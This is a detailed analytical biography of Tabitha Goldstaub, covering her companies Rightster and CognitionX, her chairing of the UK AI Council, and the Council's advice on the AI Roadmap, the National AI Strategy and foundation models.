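# Tabitha Goldstaub: from technology entrepreneur to chair of the UK AI Council

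## Her companies: Rightster, CognitionX and the CogX festival

Tabitha Goldstaub is a British technology entrepreneur who chaired the AI Council, the independent expert committee that advised the UK government on artificial intelligence from 2019 to 2023. Before ministers appointed her in June 2018, she had co-founded the video distributor Rightster and the AI business CognitionX, which ran the CogX festival. Her career matters to UK AI policy because she chaired the council while the government wrote its 2021 National AI Strategy, and because she came to the role from a company that explained AI to businesses and politicians.

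### Video: t5m and Rightster

Goldstaub was on a foundation course in graphic design at Wimbledon College of Arts when Facebook launched, and its immediacy fascinated her. She then took a degree in advertising at University of the Arts London, where she also began designing websites. But she told the journalist Charlotte Metcalf, in *Conversations at Scarfes Bar*, that she was "far too dyslexic to learn coding".

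After graduating, Goldstaub joined t5m (short for "the fifth medium"), an online television network whose founder and chief executive, Charlie Muirhead, had already started several telecoms software companies. According to *About*, a page on Muirhead's own website, the first of these floated in 2000 at a value of £1 billion. Goldstaub became t5m's director of video syndication, responsible for placing its programmes on other websites and earning money from them there. She saw that many other video owners needed the same help, so she and Muirhead built Rightster to provide it.

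Rightster's customers were businesses. A sports league or news agency uploaded a video once, and Rightster's software distributed it to the client's own site, social media, newspapers, magazines, blogs and YouTube. The income came from advertising, licence fees, paid placement or direct payment by viewers. Rightster also ran multi-channel networks, which are groups of YouTube channels that share one company to manage their distribution and advertising. By late 2013 it was working with more than 750 video owners and 6,500 publishers that wanted video to show. TBI's *Rightster launches IPO and staffs up* (2013) lists the Press Association, The Guardian, Condé Nast, the British Fashion Council and the Australian Football League among its clients. Goldstaub worked on fashion for a time, including early livestreams from London Fashion Week. By her own account she was in the back room, at a time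 when television still ran on tapes.

At different times she was Rightster's head of fashion, head of brand solutions, marketing director and general manager of its New York office. In her last post, as co-head of product, she managed the plan for the software and put together a data science team to automate distribution, according to *Tabitha Goldstaub*, a short 2017 biography from Make It Your Business. Biographies call her a co-founder, but when the company floated, it named Muirhead alone as founder and dated the founding to May 2011. Muirhead's own website says he co-founded it in 2010 but doesn't name anyone else.

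Rightster's shares began trading on 12 November 2013 on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, as the company's *First Day of Dealings* (2013) records. Make It Your Business, Bennett School's *Tabitha Goldstaub* (a Cambridge University profile) and Women's Forum's *Tabitha Goldstaub* (a conference biography) wrongly date the flotation to 2011, probably because the company was founded that year. The £20.4 million usually quoted is the amount raised by selling 34,083,333 new shares at 60 pence each, which came to £18.4 million after expenses. At that share price the whole company was worth about £69.8 million, so the new investors, chiefly the fund manager Invesco, had bought about 29 per cent of it.

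Rightster lost £19.3 million before tax in 2013 on revenue of £6.2 million, according to Alliance News' *Rightster loss widens as it ups investment, headcount*. The loss was more than the flotation had raised after costs. Revenue had more than tripled from £1.9 million, but the earlier figure covered only nine months (Rightster, 2014). Rightster bought Base79, another YouTube network, in 2014 and later became Brave Bison. Goldstaub left in 2015, after four acquisitions.

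### CognitionX and its festival

CognitionX grew out of the difficulties of Rightster's data science team. In a June 2017 City A.M. profile, *Meet Charlie Muirhead and Tabitha Goldstaub from Cogx*, Muirhead recalled that the pair had wanted to use machine learning to improve Rightster's service but could not work out what technology was available. They hired data scientists, who were also ill-equipped, because analysing data and building the systems to run it on are different jobs. If people with their experience were lost, most businesses would be too, so in 2015 they started CognitionX to provide an organised store of knowledge about AI, free to anyone from a schoolchild to a chief executive.

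CognitionX earned nothing from the knowledge it gave away, so it looked for income in several places. By 2018 it was calling itself an "AI advice platform", where organisations could put questions to a worldwide network of AI experts, who answered for free or charged a fee. It also took on commissioned research, the best-known example being the study for the Mayor of London described below. With the London School of Economics and the start-up network Capital Enterprise, it was a delivery partner in a government-funded scheme to help small shops, restaurants and hotels adopt AI, according to the Mayor of London's *Mayor to help SMEs harness the power of AI*. The company also ran events, which were probably its largest source of income by the end of the decade. Muirhead writes that the pandemic cut CognitionX's revenue by more than 70 per cent, and a decline in online advice alone seems unlikely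 to explain so large a fall.

According to its current website, CogX began with a daily newsletter and weekly dinners and meetups for the few people in London then building or funding AI, holding more than 100 gatherings between 2015 and 2017. The first festival followed in June 2017, with 1,500 delegates. FF News reported that it covered 18 topics, each with a keynote speech, a panel and a smaller working session, and that the organisers planned to publish 18 reports of recommendations from these. In 2018 CogX moved to Tobacco Dock, a converted warehouse in east London, and drew 6,500 people and over 370 speakers. That year the Prime Minister, Theresa May, presented the festival's Rising Star awards at 10 Downing Street.

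CogX gives figures of 20,000 for the following year and 44,000 for 2020. Unlike the earlier figures, the 2020 one counts registrations, and Verdict's *CognitionX and CogX founder Charlie Muirhead on technology* (2020) noted that the event took place entirely online that year. Registering on a website takes less effort than spending a day at Tobacco Dock, so actual attendance surely grew less steeply than the figures did.

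Muirhead was CognitionX's chief executive throughout. He is also the only director listed in the official register, Companies House's *People for COGNITIONX LTD*, where Goldstaub's name does not appear, so formal responsibility for running the company was his. CognitionX's *2018 CogX UK Rising Star Awards Presented by Prime Minister Theresa May* credits both with founding the company. Goldstaub arranged the first CogX, though Muirhead writes that he founded the festival. Speakers Associates' *Tabitha Goldstaub*, an agency's sales page, gives her title as festival director, but it also says the festival peaked at 6,500 delegates, so it is not a source to rely on heavily.

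The City A.M. profile is better evidence of how they divided the work, because it was written while they were doing it. Muirhead talked about technology and the company, while Goldstaub talked about the public and Parliament. She thought newspapers frightened people with pictures from the *Terminator* films, and that MPs could not yet look after their constituents where AI was concerned. She was spending as much time with MPs as she could, and wanted their role settled within months. "I think they're listening though," she said. A year later the government made her chair of the AI Council.

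Alongside CognitionX, Goldstaub founded Future Girl Corp in 2016 with the entrepreneur Sharmadean Reid. It held free monthly events for women who wanted to start companies. Goldstaub taught some of the material, including a lecture on how to profile a product's likely users.

### The report for the Mayor of London

In March 2018 the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, commissioned CognitionX to gather evidence for the city's AI policy. Bdaily's *Mayor of London calls for study to highlight AI impact* (2018) described the aim as finding out what the Mayor could do to help firms adopt AI, to attract AI companies and to remove obstacles. Goldstaub led the team, and the report was published that June as *London: The AI Growth Capital of Europe*. It lists its seven authors, including Goldstaub, alphabetically, so it is not clear who wrote which parts.

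Allott, Endsor and colleagues used CognitionX's own directory of AI companies, checked against public information. They also used a questionnaire, the Mayor's London AI Innovation Census, which had 312 responses by 18 May 2018, 237 of them from AI suppliers with headquarters in London. In addition, they interviewed more than 40 experts and held two round tables.

Their main finding was that London had 758 AI suppliers, 645 of them with headquarters there, which was double the number in Paris and Berlin combined. The rate at which new suppliers appeared had grown by 42 per cent a year between 2008 and 2016, compared with 24 per cent worldwide. Investment had passed £200 million in 2017, up by more than half in a year, and 43 per cent of suppliers had a founder from outside the UK. They thought London's particular advantage was demand, because a young company could sell to banks, insurers,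 law firms and other large customers without leaving the city.

The report's count of 758 suppliers included any organisation that sold at least one product using AI "to some degree", whatever else it sold. It also included research organisations with no product, and the team's policy was to include borderline cases. Muirhead had told City A.M. the year before that he took AI to cover everything from simple decision trees upwards, and the report's definition is similarly broad. The report states its definition openly, and there is nothing improper in a broad one, but it makes 758 a count of companies involved with AI in some way, which is a much larger group than companies that developed it.

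The comparison with other cities would still hold under a broad definition if the team had applied it equally thoroughly everywhere, but that is doubtful. CognitionX had spent three years getting to know London's AI companies and ran a census only there. For Paris and Berlin it relied on its own data and a range of commercial databases, so it probably missed more small firms in those cities. A related weakness is that the team used the census to compare London with rival cities, even though most respondents had chosen London for their own headquarters.

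The client is another reason for caution. Khan wrote in his foreword that he had commissioned the research to discover "the facts behind what many already know to be true", namely that London was the AI capital of Europe, and the report reached that conclusion. Bdaily had described a study that would identify actions for the Mayor, but the published report has chapters on London's strengths and none on recommendations. Verdict, covering the launch, pointed out that Paris had overtaken London as the most attractive European city for investors. The report is useful as a directory, but its argument is promotional. London may well have been ahead of Paris and Berlin in 2018, but the method can't support a figure as precise as "double".

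### What became of the companies

Goldstaub left CognitionX in 2022. The Cambridge profile, which seems to date from 2023, describes her as "a friend" supporting CogX's autumn event.

CognitionX was by then in serious trouble. It had tried other products, including a platform for live video sessions and an app for saving and sharing podcast snippets, described in Welcome to the Jungle's *Personalised podcast snippets app*, but neither rescued it. On 29 September 2022 the company went into administration, in which insolvency specialists take control of a company that cannot pay its debts, according to The Gazette's *Appointment of Administrators* (2022). It then entered a company voluntary arrangement, an agreement with creditors to repay some or all of its debts over time. In October 2024 the two specialists supervising the arrangement asked the court to close the company, according to The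 Gazette's *Petitions to Wind Up (Companies)* (2024), and the court made the order on 10 December, according to its *Winding-Up Orders* (2024). Muirhead blames the pandemic for the company's failure.

Separate companies kept the festival going for a while after its parent company, CognitionX, went into administration. One of them, an existing company called Real Energy Network Limited, changed its name to CogX Festival Ltd in August 2022 (Companies House, *Company Overview for COGX FESTIVAL LTD*), about six weeks before CognitionX's administrators were appointed. In September 2023 Muirhead took CogX to the O2 Arena, its most ambitious venue yet. Ticket sales fell far short and the losses were substantial.

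CogX told unpaid suppliers that their money would come after an event in Los Angeles in May 2024. By that October the tax authority, HMRC, had petitioned to wind up the business, as Sifted's *CogX issued winding up petition by UK tax authority HMRC* (2024) reported. Sifted also found eight court judgments against CogX companies, six of them from 2024, for sums between £2,000 and £15,000. A spokesperson said, "Our plan to scale post-Covid was unsuccessful," and added that creditors would have to wait for a funding round in November. A petition against one of the companies, CogX Ltd, was on the court's list for 19 March 2025, according to Winding Up Petition Solicitors' *Companies winding up cause list 19 March 2025* (2025).

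Muirhead writes that he closed the festival business in 2025, after two final events in Los Angeles and London that broke even. He dates both events to 2025, but that must be a mistake, since Sifted was already describing them in October 2024. Some of the companies stayed on the register. TinyTax's *COGX FESTIVAL LTD* shows that CogX Festival Ltd was still active at the end of 2025, with its accounts six months overdue. In 2026 Muirhead is running online shows, awards, a start-up incubator and invitation-only discussions of 30 to 80 people under the CogX name, and he signs himself "CEO & Co-founder".

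## Chairing the AI Council: appointment, powers and closure

### Where the Council came from

The idea of an AI Council came from the Hall-Pesenti Review, an independent study of the UK's AI industry that the government announced in March 2017. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of the AI company BenevolentTech, led the review and presented their proposals that October (UK government, 2017). *Recommendations of the review* (UK government, 2017) lists 18 items, two-thirds of which concern data, skills and research. One of the others proposes that ministers work with industry and experts to set up a council "to help coordinate and grow AI in the UK".

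Ministers took this up in the AI Sector Deal, an agreement with industry announced on 26 April 2018. More than 50 companies and organisations had contributed to the deal, which was worth up to £0.95 billion, about £600 million of it newly allocated (UK government, 2018). The *AI Sector Deal* describes the Council as a "central forum" where leaders from industry, academia and government would identify problems and agree what to do about them. A new unit of civil servants, the Office for AI, would support the Council and carry out the deal. Another new body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, would be mainly responsible for ethics. Hall and Pesenti, who had proposed the Council, signed the deal's foreword alongside the two Cabinet ministers responsible.

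### The appointments of 2018 and 2019

On 26 June 2018 the Digital Secretary, Matt Hancock, named Goldstaub as the Council's chair and spokesperson. The UK government announced her appointment in *World-leading expert Demis Hassabis to advise new Government Office for Artificial Intelligence*, which covered three people with different jobs.

Goldstaub was to chair the Council and serve as AI Business Champion. In the second role she would work with ministers to publicise the AI and Data Grand Challenge, one of four long-term goals in the government's industrial strategy, and to bring businesses into the challenge. Hall became Skills Champion for the same challenge. Hassabis, the co-founder and chief executive of DeepMind, became an adviser to the civil servants in the Office for AI and had no seat on the Council. The UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021) names all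 three in one sentence about the Council's creation, which makes their roles easy to confuse, but Hassabis is on neither of the Council's published membership lists.

The government cited Goldstaub's companies and her report for the Mayor of London as her credentials. These credentials were not in AI research, but the job mostly involved bringing people together and explaining AI to businesses, which she had been doing at CognitionX for three years. The rules required only an invitation from the Secretaries of State for business and for digital, with no mention of an open competition.

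The council had no members for the first eleven months that Goldstaub chaired it. She helped choose the members with the Office for AI, Business Secretary Greg Clark and Hancock's successor, Jeremy Wright. The UK government's *Leading experts appointed to AI Council* named 21 people on 16 May 2019. They first met on 9 September, more than fourteen months after Goldstaub's appointment.

In June 2018 the Council was officially described as "a new industry body" for increasing growth in the AI sector and promoting AI elsewhere in the economy. By May 2019 it was described as an independent expert committee, and its purpose now included the ethical use of AI. The later description fits the membership better, because many members worked in universities or public bodies.

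### What the chair could and could not do

Under the UK government's *AI Council Terms of Reference*, Goldstaub and the two Secretaries of State jointly invited the members, and she kept the membership under review with the Office for AI. She was the main spokesperson to the media. Ministers from both departments had to attend at least once a year, and she could invite them whenever an item concerned them. Other guests, including policy officials, needed her agreement to attend. She was also to meet the Secretaries of State once a year to discuss the Council's programme and progress.

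Access to ministers was probably the most useful of these powers, and she got it. Ministers came to five of the Council's first seven quarterly meetings. The Business Secretary, Alok Sharma, took questions about skills and tax relief for investors, according to the AI Council's minutes of December 2020. At the next meeting, the Digital Secretary, Oliver Dowden, discussed the government's commitment to a National AI Strategy on the day it was announced, according to the minutes of March 2021.

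But neither Goldstaub nor the Council could make anybody do anything. The Council was a non-statutory committee, so ministers had set it up without an Act of Parliament and could close it without one. Its members were volunteers who sat as individuals, not for their employers, and were expected to give about two days a quarter. The terms don't mention pay for the chair either. Civil servants from the Office for AI arranged the meetings, took the minutes, coordinated the papers and advised on the Council's annual priorities. Members could not disclose papers until these civil servants had released them.

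The general election of December 2019 showed how much the Council depended on its secretariat. By then, more than 500 people and organisations had answered a call to help its working groups, according to the AI Council's minutes of December 2019. Under pre-election restrictions, officials could only listen and take notes at that month's meeting, which became an informal workshop, and they could not formally rejoin the groups until January. But members sometimes decided the Council's direction themselves. In June 2020 they decided that commenting on successive government strategies was not enough and that they should write their own, according to that month's minutes. Their strategy became the AI Roadmap.

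The Council's closest thing to a power was a rule that departments must respond to its recommendations at its next meeting, though they were free to reject them. The Roadmap came out in January 2021, and the minutes of the March meeting record the plan for a national strategy but no reply to the individual recommendations.

A further difficulty was that the Council had to promote AI as well as advise on it, and it is hard to criticise a policy severely while championing it. The Council's terms included work on public perception and on raising the profile of the Grand Challenge. The UK government's *AI Council* page lists "tackling negative perceptions" of AI, to boost confidence in it, as one of three main areas of focus. Goldstaub therefore chaired an independent committee that was also meant to publicise a government programme, and as Business Champion she had the same task in her own right.

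### The members

The 21 people named in 2019 came from large companies such as DeepMind, Microsoft, Mastercard and Ocado, start-ups such as the AI company Faculty, universities, and public bodies including the BBC, the NHS Digital Academy and the national research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Counting Goldstaub, half of the Council were women. Nobody came from a trade union or a consumer group, a surprising gap for a committee concerned with what the public thought of AI.

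Some members rarely attended. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, missed the first three meetings. The AI Council's minutes of March 2020 list him under Google, and by June he was no longer a member. Alice Webb of the BBC left at about the same time. Kriti Sharma, the founder of AI for Good, came to the first meeting and missed the next five. In March 2021 Goldstaub confirmed that Sharma had stepped down "by mutual consent owing to other commitments".

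Adrian Joseph of BT and Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind joined at that March meeting. Ottoline Leyser, the head of UKRI, attended as an observer in 2021 and was a full member by the time of the AI Council's April 2023 minutes. Alice Bentinck of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First and Chris Bishop of Microsoft had left by then.

The council kept fairly well to the rule that members served as individuals. Mark Walport stayed on after he left UKRI, and Paul Clarke after he left Ocado. But one DeepMind executive followed another on the council, and UKRI's new head eventually joined her predecessor there, so employers seem to have mattered more than the rule implied.

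The Council's membership changed very little. At the end it had 20 members, including Goldstaub, and 17 of them had served since 2019.

### The rule on private interests

CognitionX sold businesses access to AI experts, and as AI Business Champion, Goldstaub encouraged businesses to use AI. The government knew about this overlap when it appointed her, since it described the company and the role in the same announcement. In June 2019, a month after the government named the Council's members, Wright gave a keynote speech at CogX, and the government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* included a photograph of the speech.

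The terms of reference barred members from using the Council to promote their private interests or those of connected businesses, and from misusing information from their Council work for personal gain. Members also had to follow the Seven Principles of Public Life, the standards for anyone in public office in the UK, which include declaring and resolving any interests. Published meeting summaries were to leave out who had said what, except where a conflict of interest needed recording.

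The minutes of eleven meetings between September 2019 and June 2023 record no declaration of interest by Goldstaub or anyone else, though a member could have made one to the secretariat outside a meeting. No one seems to have criticised her dual role in print. There is no evidence that she broke the rule, and a minister's speech at her company's festival is not a breach.

Because the Council drew heavily on the industry, many other members also worked for organisations with a stake in AI policy. Goldstaub's position was more delicate because she helped choose the members and spoke for the Council in public. A published register of interests would have been a simple safeguard, but the terms did not require one. The overlap shrank when she left CognitionX in 2022, about a year before the Council closed.

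### How the Council closed

By September 2021 the government had completed commitments in the Sector Deal and was about to publish its National AI Strategy, so the Council was already discussing what its role should be next, according to its minutes. In its March 2023 White Paper on AI regulation, the government promised to "review the role of the AI Council". The following month officials briefed members on a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million to start work on the large, adaptable AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. Members offered it their support.

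On 13 June the former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague called for the government to dissolve the Council (Blair and Hague, 2023). They argued in *A New National Purpose* that the government's advisers had failed to notice large language models, and the transformer design behind them, until ChatGPT was in the headlines. They thought expertise in the most advanced AI now lay mainly in companies at the frontier, and that the government should listen more to leading global technology firms.

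Their complaint was about official advice in general. How far it applies to the Council depends partly on the Council's own briefing on foundation models, which the next section covers. The Council also had closer ties to those firms than they implied, since DeepMind had held a seat for most of the Council's existence. Their report can't have helped the Council, but it probably didn't cause the closure, because the government had promised its review in March and officials had a replacement ready to present only eight days after the report.

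At the Council's last meeting, on 21 June 2023, Goldstaub thanked members and told them that they would not meet again as a group. According to the AI Council's minutes of June 2023, a senior official then said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would in future consult experts from across the technology sector as issues arose, and would invite Council members to take part. Members wanted the new arrangement to provide critical challenge, look ahead to new technologies and include a variety of backgrounds and viewpoints. The minutes record no objection to the closure, but they are brief and rarely attribute views by name.

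The UK government then announced the closure publicly on 7 July in *AI Council* (2023), saying that the members' terms were ending and that the department wanted a wider group of advisers on a range of subjects including AI. That October, the minister Scully (2023) repeated both reasons in a written answer to Parliament, *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, and added that the aim was to "expand the diversity of input".

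The first reason is weak. The announcement cited the rule that members sat for up to three years, but most of them had passed that point in 2022 and stayed on. It left out that the terms of reference allowed a second period of three years, which would have taken the original members to 2025. Joseph and Ibrahim had not yet served three years. Even if every term had run out, ministers could have appointed new members. The second reason is better, because the technology had changed so much by 2023 that a council barely changed since 2019 was not obviously the right source of advice.

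Hall gave a different account to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 17 October. She said the government had "disbanded" the Council and that no independent advisory board was now taking AI policy to ministers (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She thought ministers had become preoccupied with the safety of the most advanced models, at the expense of skills, education and the rest of the national strategy. She did not know whether she was still Skills Champion. She wanted a council back, with different people if necessary, to "hold the Government's feet to the fire".

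Hall was hardly neutral, as she admitted to the committee, because she had proposed the Council and then sat on it. But she was right about the gap. The government had also taken the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation fully into the department that year, as The Record reported, and had closed its advisory board. In July, Carter's *UK Gov Establishing "Wider Group of Expertise" In Lieu of AI Council* noted that the department had not yet said who the new advisers would be. Nine days after Hall's evidence, and four months after the Council's last meeting, Scully still wrote that the department "will be establishing" the group. Even once the group existed, advisers whom officials consulted one at a time would have no agenda of their own, no right to a reply from departments and no chair who could ask a minister to attend.

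## What the Council advised and what government did

The Council's main piece of advice was the AI Roadmap, which set out what its members thought a national AI strategy should contain. It was published on 6 January 2021, within a week of the end of the Brexit transition period, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *AI Council AI Roadmap* (2021). The Council's 20 members at the time drew on the views of more than 100 outside experts, and the AI Council's *AI Roadmap* lists 32 of them in its acknowledgements. They include Demis Hassabis and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, as well as the government's own Chief Scientific Adviser and the National Statistician. Because some of these advisers already worked for the government, it is hard to tell who came up with the recommendations. It is also unclear which parts, if any, Goldstaub wrote.

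### The Roadmap's argument

The Council grouped its 16 recommendations under four "pillars". Three concern research, three concern skills and diversity, and four concern data, infrastructure and public trust. The other six are about getting AI into use across the country, with separate items on health, climate and defence.

The Council advised the government to "double down" on its recent investment in AI, but also to expect disruption and plan for the next 10 to 50 years. These recommendations are harder to combine than the Council acknowledged, because money committed to existing programmes for a decade is not available when the technology changes direction.

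AI soon changed direction. Council members understood that recent progress had come from vastly larger datasets, networks and computing power, but their examples of the next generation of AI were systems that learn from small datasets and systems connected to the human nervous system. They did not mention large language models, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 the previous summer.

Few of the recommendations included a cost, a quantity or a date. An exception was postgraduate training, where the Council thought demand would justify five to ten times as many places as the Hall-Pesenti Review had proposed. The Council said that the Roadmap was not a draft strategy and that ministers would have to set the priorities. That was reasonable for a committee of volunteers, but it also made it easy for the government to welcome the advice without acting on it.

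The Council also asked for assured long-term public funding for the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, whose chief executive, Adrian Smith, sat on the Council. Members also wanted the institute to change a membership model that shut out good research teams elsewhere in the UK, so the request was not simply a favour to a colleague. The only disclosure of Smith's role was his job title, printed next to his name at the back.

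### The survey and the National AI Strategy

The government committed to a strategy about nine weeks after the Roadmap came out. Members then held a series of round tables to gather evidence for it and planned a survey of people who worked with AI, as the AI Council (2021) recorded in its May minutes.

The Turing Institute hosted the survey online and helped to analyse it. Anyone who researched, developed, worked with or used AI could take part. The invitation went out in late May through notices such as *AI Council's National AI Strategy Ecosystem Survey* (2021), on the website of the technology trade association techUK. People had until 20 June to respond and could skip any question, according to Scottish AI's *Help shape the UK AI Strategy*. The questions followed the Roadmap's four themes, according to the OECD's catalogue entry for the *AI Ecosystem Survey* (2025).

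More than 400 people and organisations responded. Marc Warner, a Council member, described the main results in *The UK has the chance to be a world leader* (2021), a post on the website of his company, Faculty.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| The UK invests enough in putting AI to use across research | about a third |
| Public investment in talent could relieve bottlenecks in AI research | about three-quarters |
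| There are barriers to recruiting and keeping top AI talent | 81% |
| The current workforce has enough training in AI skills | 18% |
| The UK should seek to lead on data governance for AI | 88% |
| More regulation of AI is a priority for public trust | over three-quarters |
| Some areas of my sector use little AI but could benefit greatly | 80% |
| Changes in the law would encourage AI adoption in my sector | about half |
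| Adoption across the country depends on government initiatives and investment | 70% |

The respondents chose to take part, and many stood to gain from public spending on AI, so their agreement that AI needed more of it isn't strong evidence. Over three-quarters of them also asked for more regulation, which is more interesting because people who build and use a technology don't usually ask for more rules on it.

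The Council and the Turing published a summary in the week of 6 September. According to the AI Council's minutes, officials took members through the strategy on 9 September. The government published it on 22 September. The summary and the members' comments came too late to have changed it much, though officials may have seen the survey responses earlier in the summer.

The *National AI Strategy* (2021), which the digital department, DCMS, presented to Parliament, was a ten-year plan in three parts, covering investment in research, skills, data and computing power; the spread of AI to every sector and region; and regulation. The University of Birmingham pointed out that it contained no new investment, although the Chancellor announced 2,000 more scholarships for master's courses in AI soon afterwards. In *Innovation and opportunity* (2021), Kazim, Almeida and colleagues read the strategy mainly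 as a "signalling" document, meant to show the direction the government intended to take. The Council's proposals were more specific, so the government's response to them helps show how far ministers were prepared to go.

### AI literacy and an online academy

The Council wanted every child to leave school with a basic sense of how AI works. It took literacy to mean knowing enough to use AI products confidently, ask sensible questions about them and recognise the risks, not knowing how to code. Goldstaub made a similar case in her own book.

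Members thought the necessary changes to the curriculum might take a decade. In the meantime they wanted training for every teacher and an online academy for AI. The academy would begin with entry-level courses for adults, ideally with accreditation that people could take from job to job. It would also hold material for teachers and support local discussions about new uses of AI. Members preferred this to a single publicity campaign because people would need reliable information for years.

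The academy appears in neither the strategy's skills chapter nor its list of actions. Ministers promised to support the National Centre for Computing Education, to find out what AI skills employees needed, and to offer adults free "Skills Bootcamps" of up to 16 weeks. The strategy aimed for people who neither built AI nor used it at work to be "excited by the possibilities". The Council had wanted to protect the public from hype as well as from misplaced fear, but making people excited about AI does not protect them from hype.

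In June 2025 a later government launched something like the academy, the AI Skills Hub. It expanded the hub in January 2026, with free courses for every adult and a target of training 10 million workers by 2030, according to Burghes's *Free AI training for all*. By then the hub had delivered one million courses, according to Holyrood's *UK Government aims to upskill 10 million workers with AI skills hub* (2026), though that doesn't mean it had trained a million people. Public Sector Executive's *UK expands free AI training to upskill 10 million adults* reports that some modules take less than 20 minutes and that learners earn a virtual badge for being able to use simple AI tools at work.

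The hub is therefore larger than anything the Council described, but its purpose is narrower, because it trains workers to use AI, while the Council also wanted citizens to be able to judge it. The government runs the programme with 23 large technology companies, according to the OECD's entry on the *UK AI Skills Hub* (2026). The founding partners include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which sell AI and so may be poorly suited to teaching the public when to distrust it.

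In June 2026 the government started a £200 million fund to help businesses learn about and adopt AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026). Three months later, Grant found in *Building an AI-ready workforce* (2026) that UK workers still lacked the skills to make full use of AI.

### Tracking diversity with data

On diversity, the Council proposed "forensically tracking" who worked in AI, as the National Cyber Security Centre had recently done for cyber security, so that the government could see which groups were missing and decide where to spend money.

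In May 2021, DCMS's *Understanding the UK AI labour market* (2021) provided a baseline from a survey of 118 firms and public bodies. In the strategy that September, ministers quoted its findings that 53 per cent of firms had no women among their AI staff and 40 per cent had nobody from an ethnic minority. The sample was small. Even if the 118 had been chosen at random, the margin of error on the first figure would be about nine percentage points either way, so a later survey of the same size could detect only a large change.

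Ministers gave moral, social and economic reasons for wanting a more diverse AI workforce, and promised to continue existing schemes. They had data on who was joining at least one of these, the new conversion courses that let graduates of other subjects take a master's in AI or data science. The courses had enrolled over 1,200 students in their first year, of whom more than 40 per cent were women, a quarter were black and 15 per cent were disabled. The Council had asked ministers to track the whole workforce, but they didn't commit to doing so.

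The government does not seem to have set up regular tracking since then either. In 2023 it commissioned a large study of the AI skills people need for life and work, which ran from that November to March 2025. The study produced 11 reports, all about skills, including DSIT's *Stakeholder engagement report* (2026). Because the study took more than two years to commission, finish and publish, it is of limited use for guiding annual budgets.

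### Public scrutiny of automated decisions

The Council's boldest proposal was a Public Interest Data Bill. It reasoned that companies make money from data about large numbers of people, while the law mostly protects people individually. A person's consent to the use of their own data does little to prevent a system from treating a whole neighbourhood badly.

The bill would have required openness about automated decisions, including the purpose of an algorithm and the data used to train it. It would also have given the public a right to give meaningful input and included the power to impose sanctions. The Council put the bill forward as one possible method, and also suggested that an independent body recommend next steps on governance.

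Ministers took up part of the first item. They promised a common standard for how public bodies disclose the algorithms they use, and the Council gave officials its views on that standard in 2021. However, the promise followed from a commitment in the National Data Strategy of September 2020, four months before the Roadmap. A government commission on racial disparities had also recommended making such disclosure compulsory for decisions that significantly affect individuals.

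The government was piloting the standard by December 2021, when the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published its *AI Barometer 2021*. Since 2024, government policy, though not law, has required central departments to publish records under it. Parliament has never passed a Public Interest Data Bill. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 went partly in the opposite direction by letting organisations make more kinds of important decisions without a human, although people can still ask for a human to review the result. As of 2026, the public can find out more about government algorithms than in 2021, but it has not gained the general right to a say in them that the Council had in mind.

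### The advice on foundation models

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the Council sent ministers a memo on foundation models. The Council asked the government to build "national capability" in them, and to begin by consulting companies, universities and civil society on what help would be useful. The possible benefits listed in the memo included personal tutors for pupils and summaries of complicated patient records for doctors.

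A longer briefing followed in April 2023. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, led the work, with Goldstaub, Wendy Hall, Nick Jennings and Warner. The briefing is much better evidence of Goldstaub's own contribution than the Roadmap, because only five people are credited.

The AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023) argues for national capability on grounds of cost. Foundation models need so much computing power, data and skilled labour that a few large companies dominated the field. The paper warns that if the government did nothing, the gap between the UK and those companies would widen and become more expensive to close. The only price it gives, an estimated $5 million to $12 million to train GPT-3, gives this argument little support, because any sizeable government could afford it. The shortages of skilled people and computing power were more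 serious, and the government had just promised £900 million for computing power.

The group thought the UK needed to be able to do seven things. The first was to test what a model can and cannot do before anyone deploys it. The second was to build responsible practice into development through standards and protocols. The third was to help British companies grow, partly through government purchasing, and the fourth was to encourage careful use of AI where society needed it, with the public sector as an early customer. The fifth was to provide shared infrastructure for open research. The last two were to work with other countries and to make sure the UK had the models it needed for national security.

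They proposed an "AI proving ground" for the testing, modelled on NACA, an aeronautics committee that the US government founded in 1915 and later absorbed into NASA. Engineers and pilots at NACA's laboratory in Virginia tested planes that others had built, worked with manufacturers on the faults they found, and set the first national standards for how a plane should handle. The UK could likewise test private companies' models without building its own.

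The comparison leaves out why aircraft manufacturers cooperated. The American government was buying the planes, so it could insist on tests. The leading AI companies were mostly American and did not depend on British orders, and the group did not explain what would make them submit a model before release. Testers also have much more to cover with a language model than with a plane, which has a fairly definite job, because people use language models for things their makers never thought of.

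The government announced its Foundation Model Taskforce in March, a month before the briefing, so the briefing can't have prompted it. The December memo could have, and the group said its work would help the taskforce decide what to do. But by early 2023 ministers would have known about ChatGPT without the Council. The Council probably made it easier for them to act quickly, and it had a good claim to have raised the need for testing early. The government renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. It has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025, and it tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

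Blair and Hague thought official advisers had noticed large language models too late. They were right that the Council was late, as its Roadmap had not mentioned such models and its memo came after ChatGPT's release, but they were less fair about its response. The Council advised ministers within weeks and had a detailed proposal four months later.

At the Council's last meeting, officials asked members where the UK should concentrate its research on AI safety. According to the AI Council's minutes of June 2023, members wanted researchers from different disciplines to work together, clear outcomes, frameworks for weighing risks against opportunities, and better public understanding of AI. They also mentioned broader intellectual property rights, though no reason is recorded. Their most useful point was that the UK should try to influence AI systems before companies release them, which was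 the idea behind the proving ground. The other suggestions are too general to guide a research programme, though the brief minutes may not reflect the full discussion.

### How much influence the Council had

In the strategy, the government wrote that the Council had "played a central role in gathering evidence" and that the Roadmap had called above all for a national strategy. At the Council's last meeting, the Secretary of State, Chloe Smith, said its members had played a key role in the UK's approach to AI, particularly through the Roadmap.

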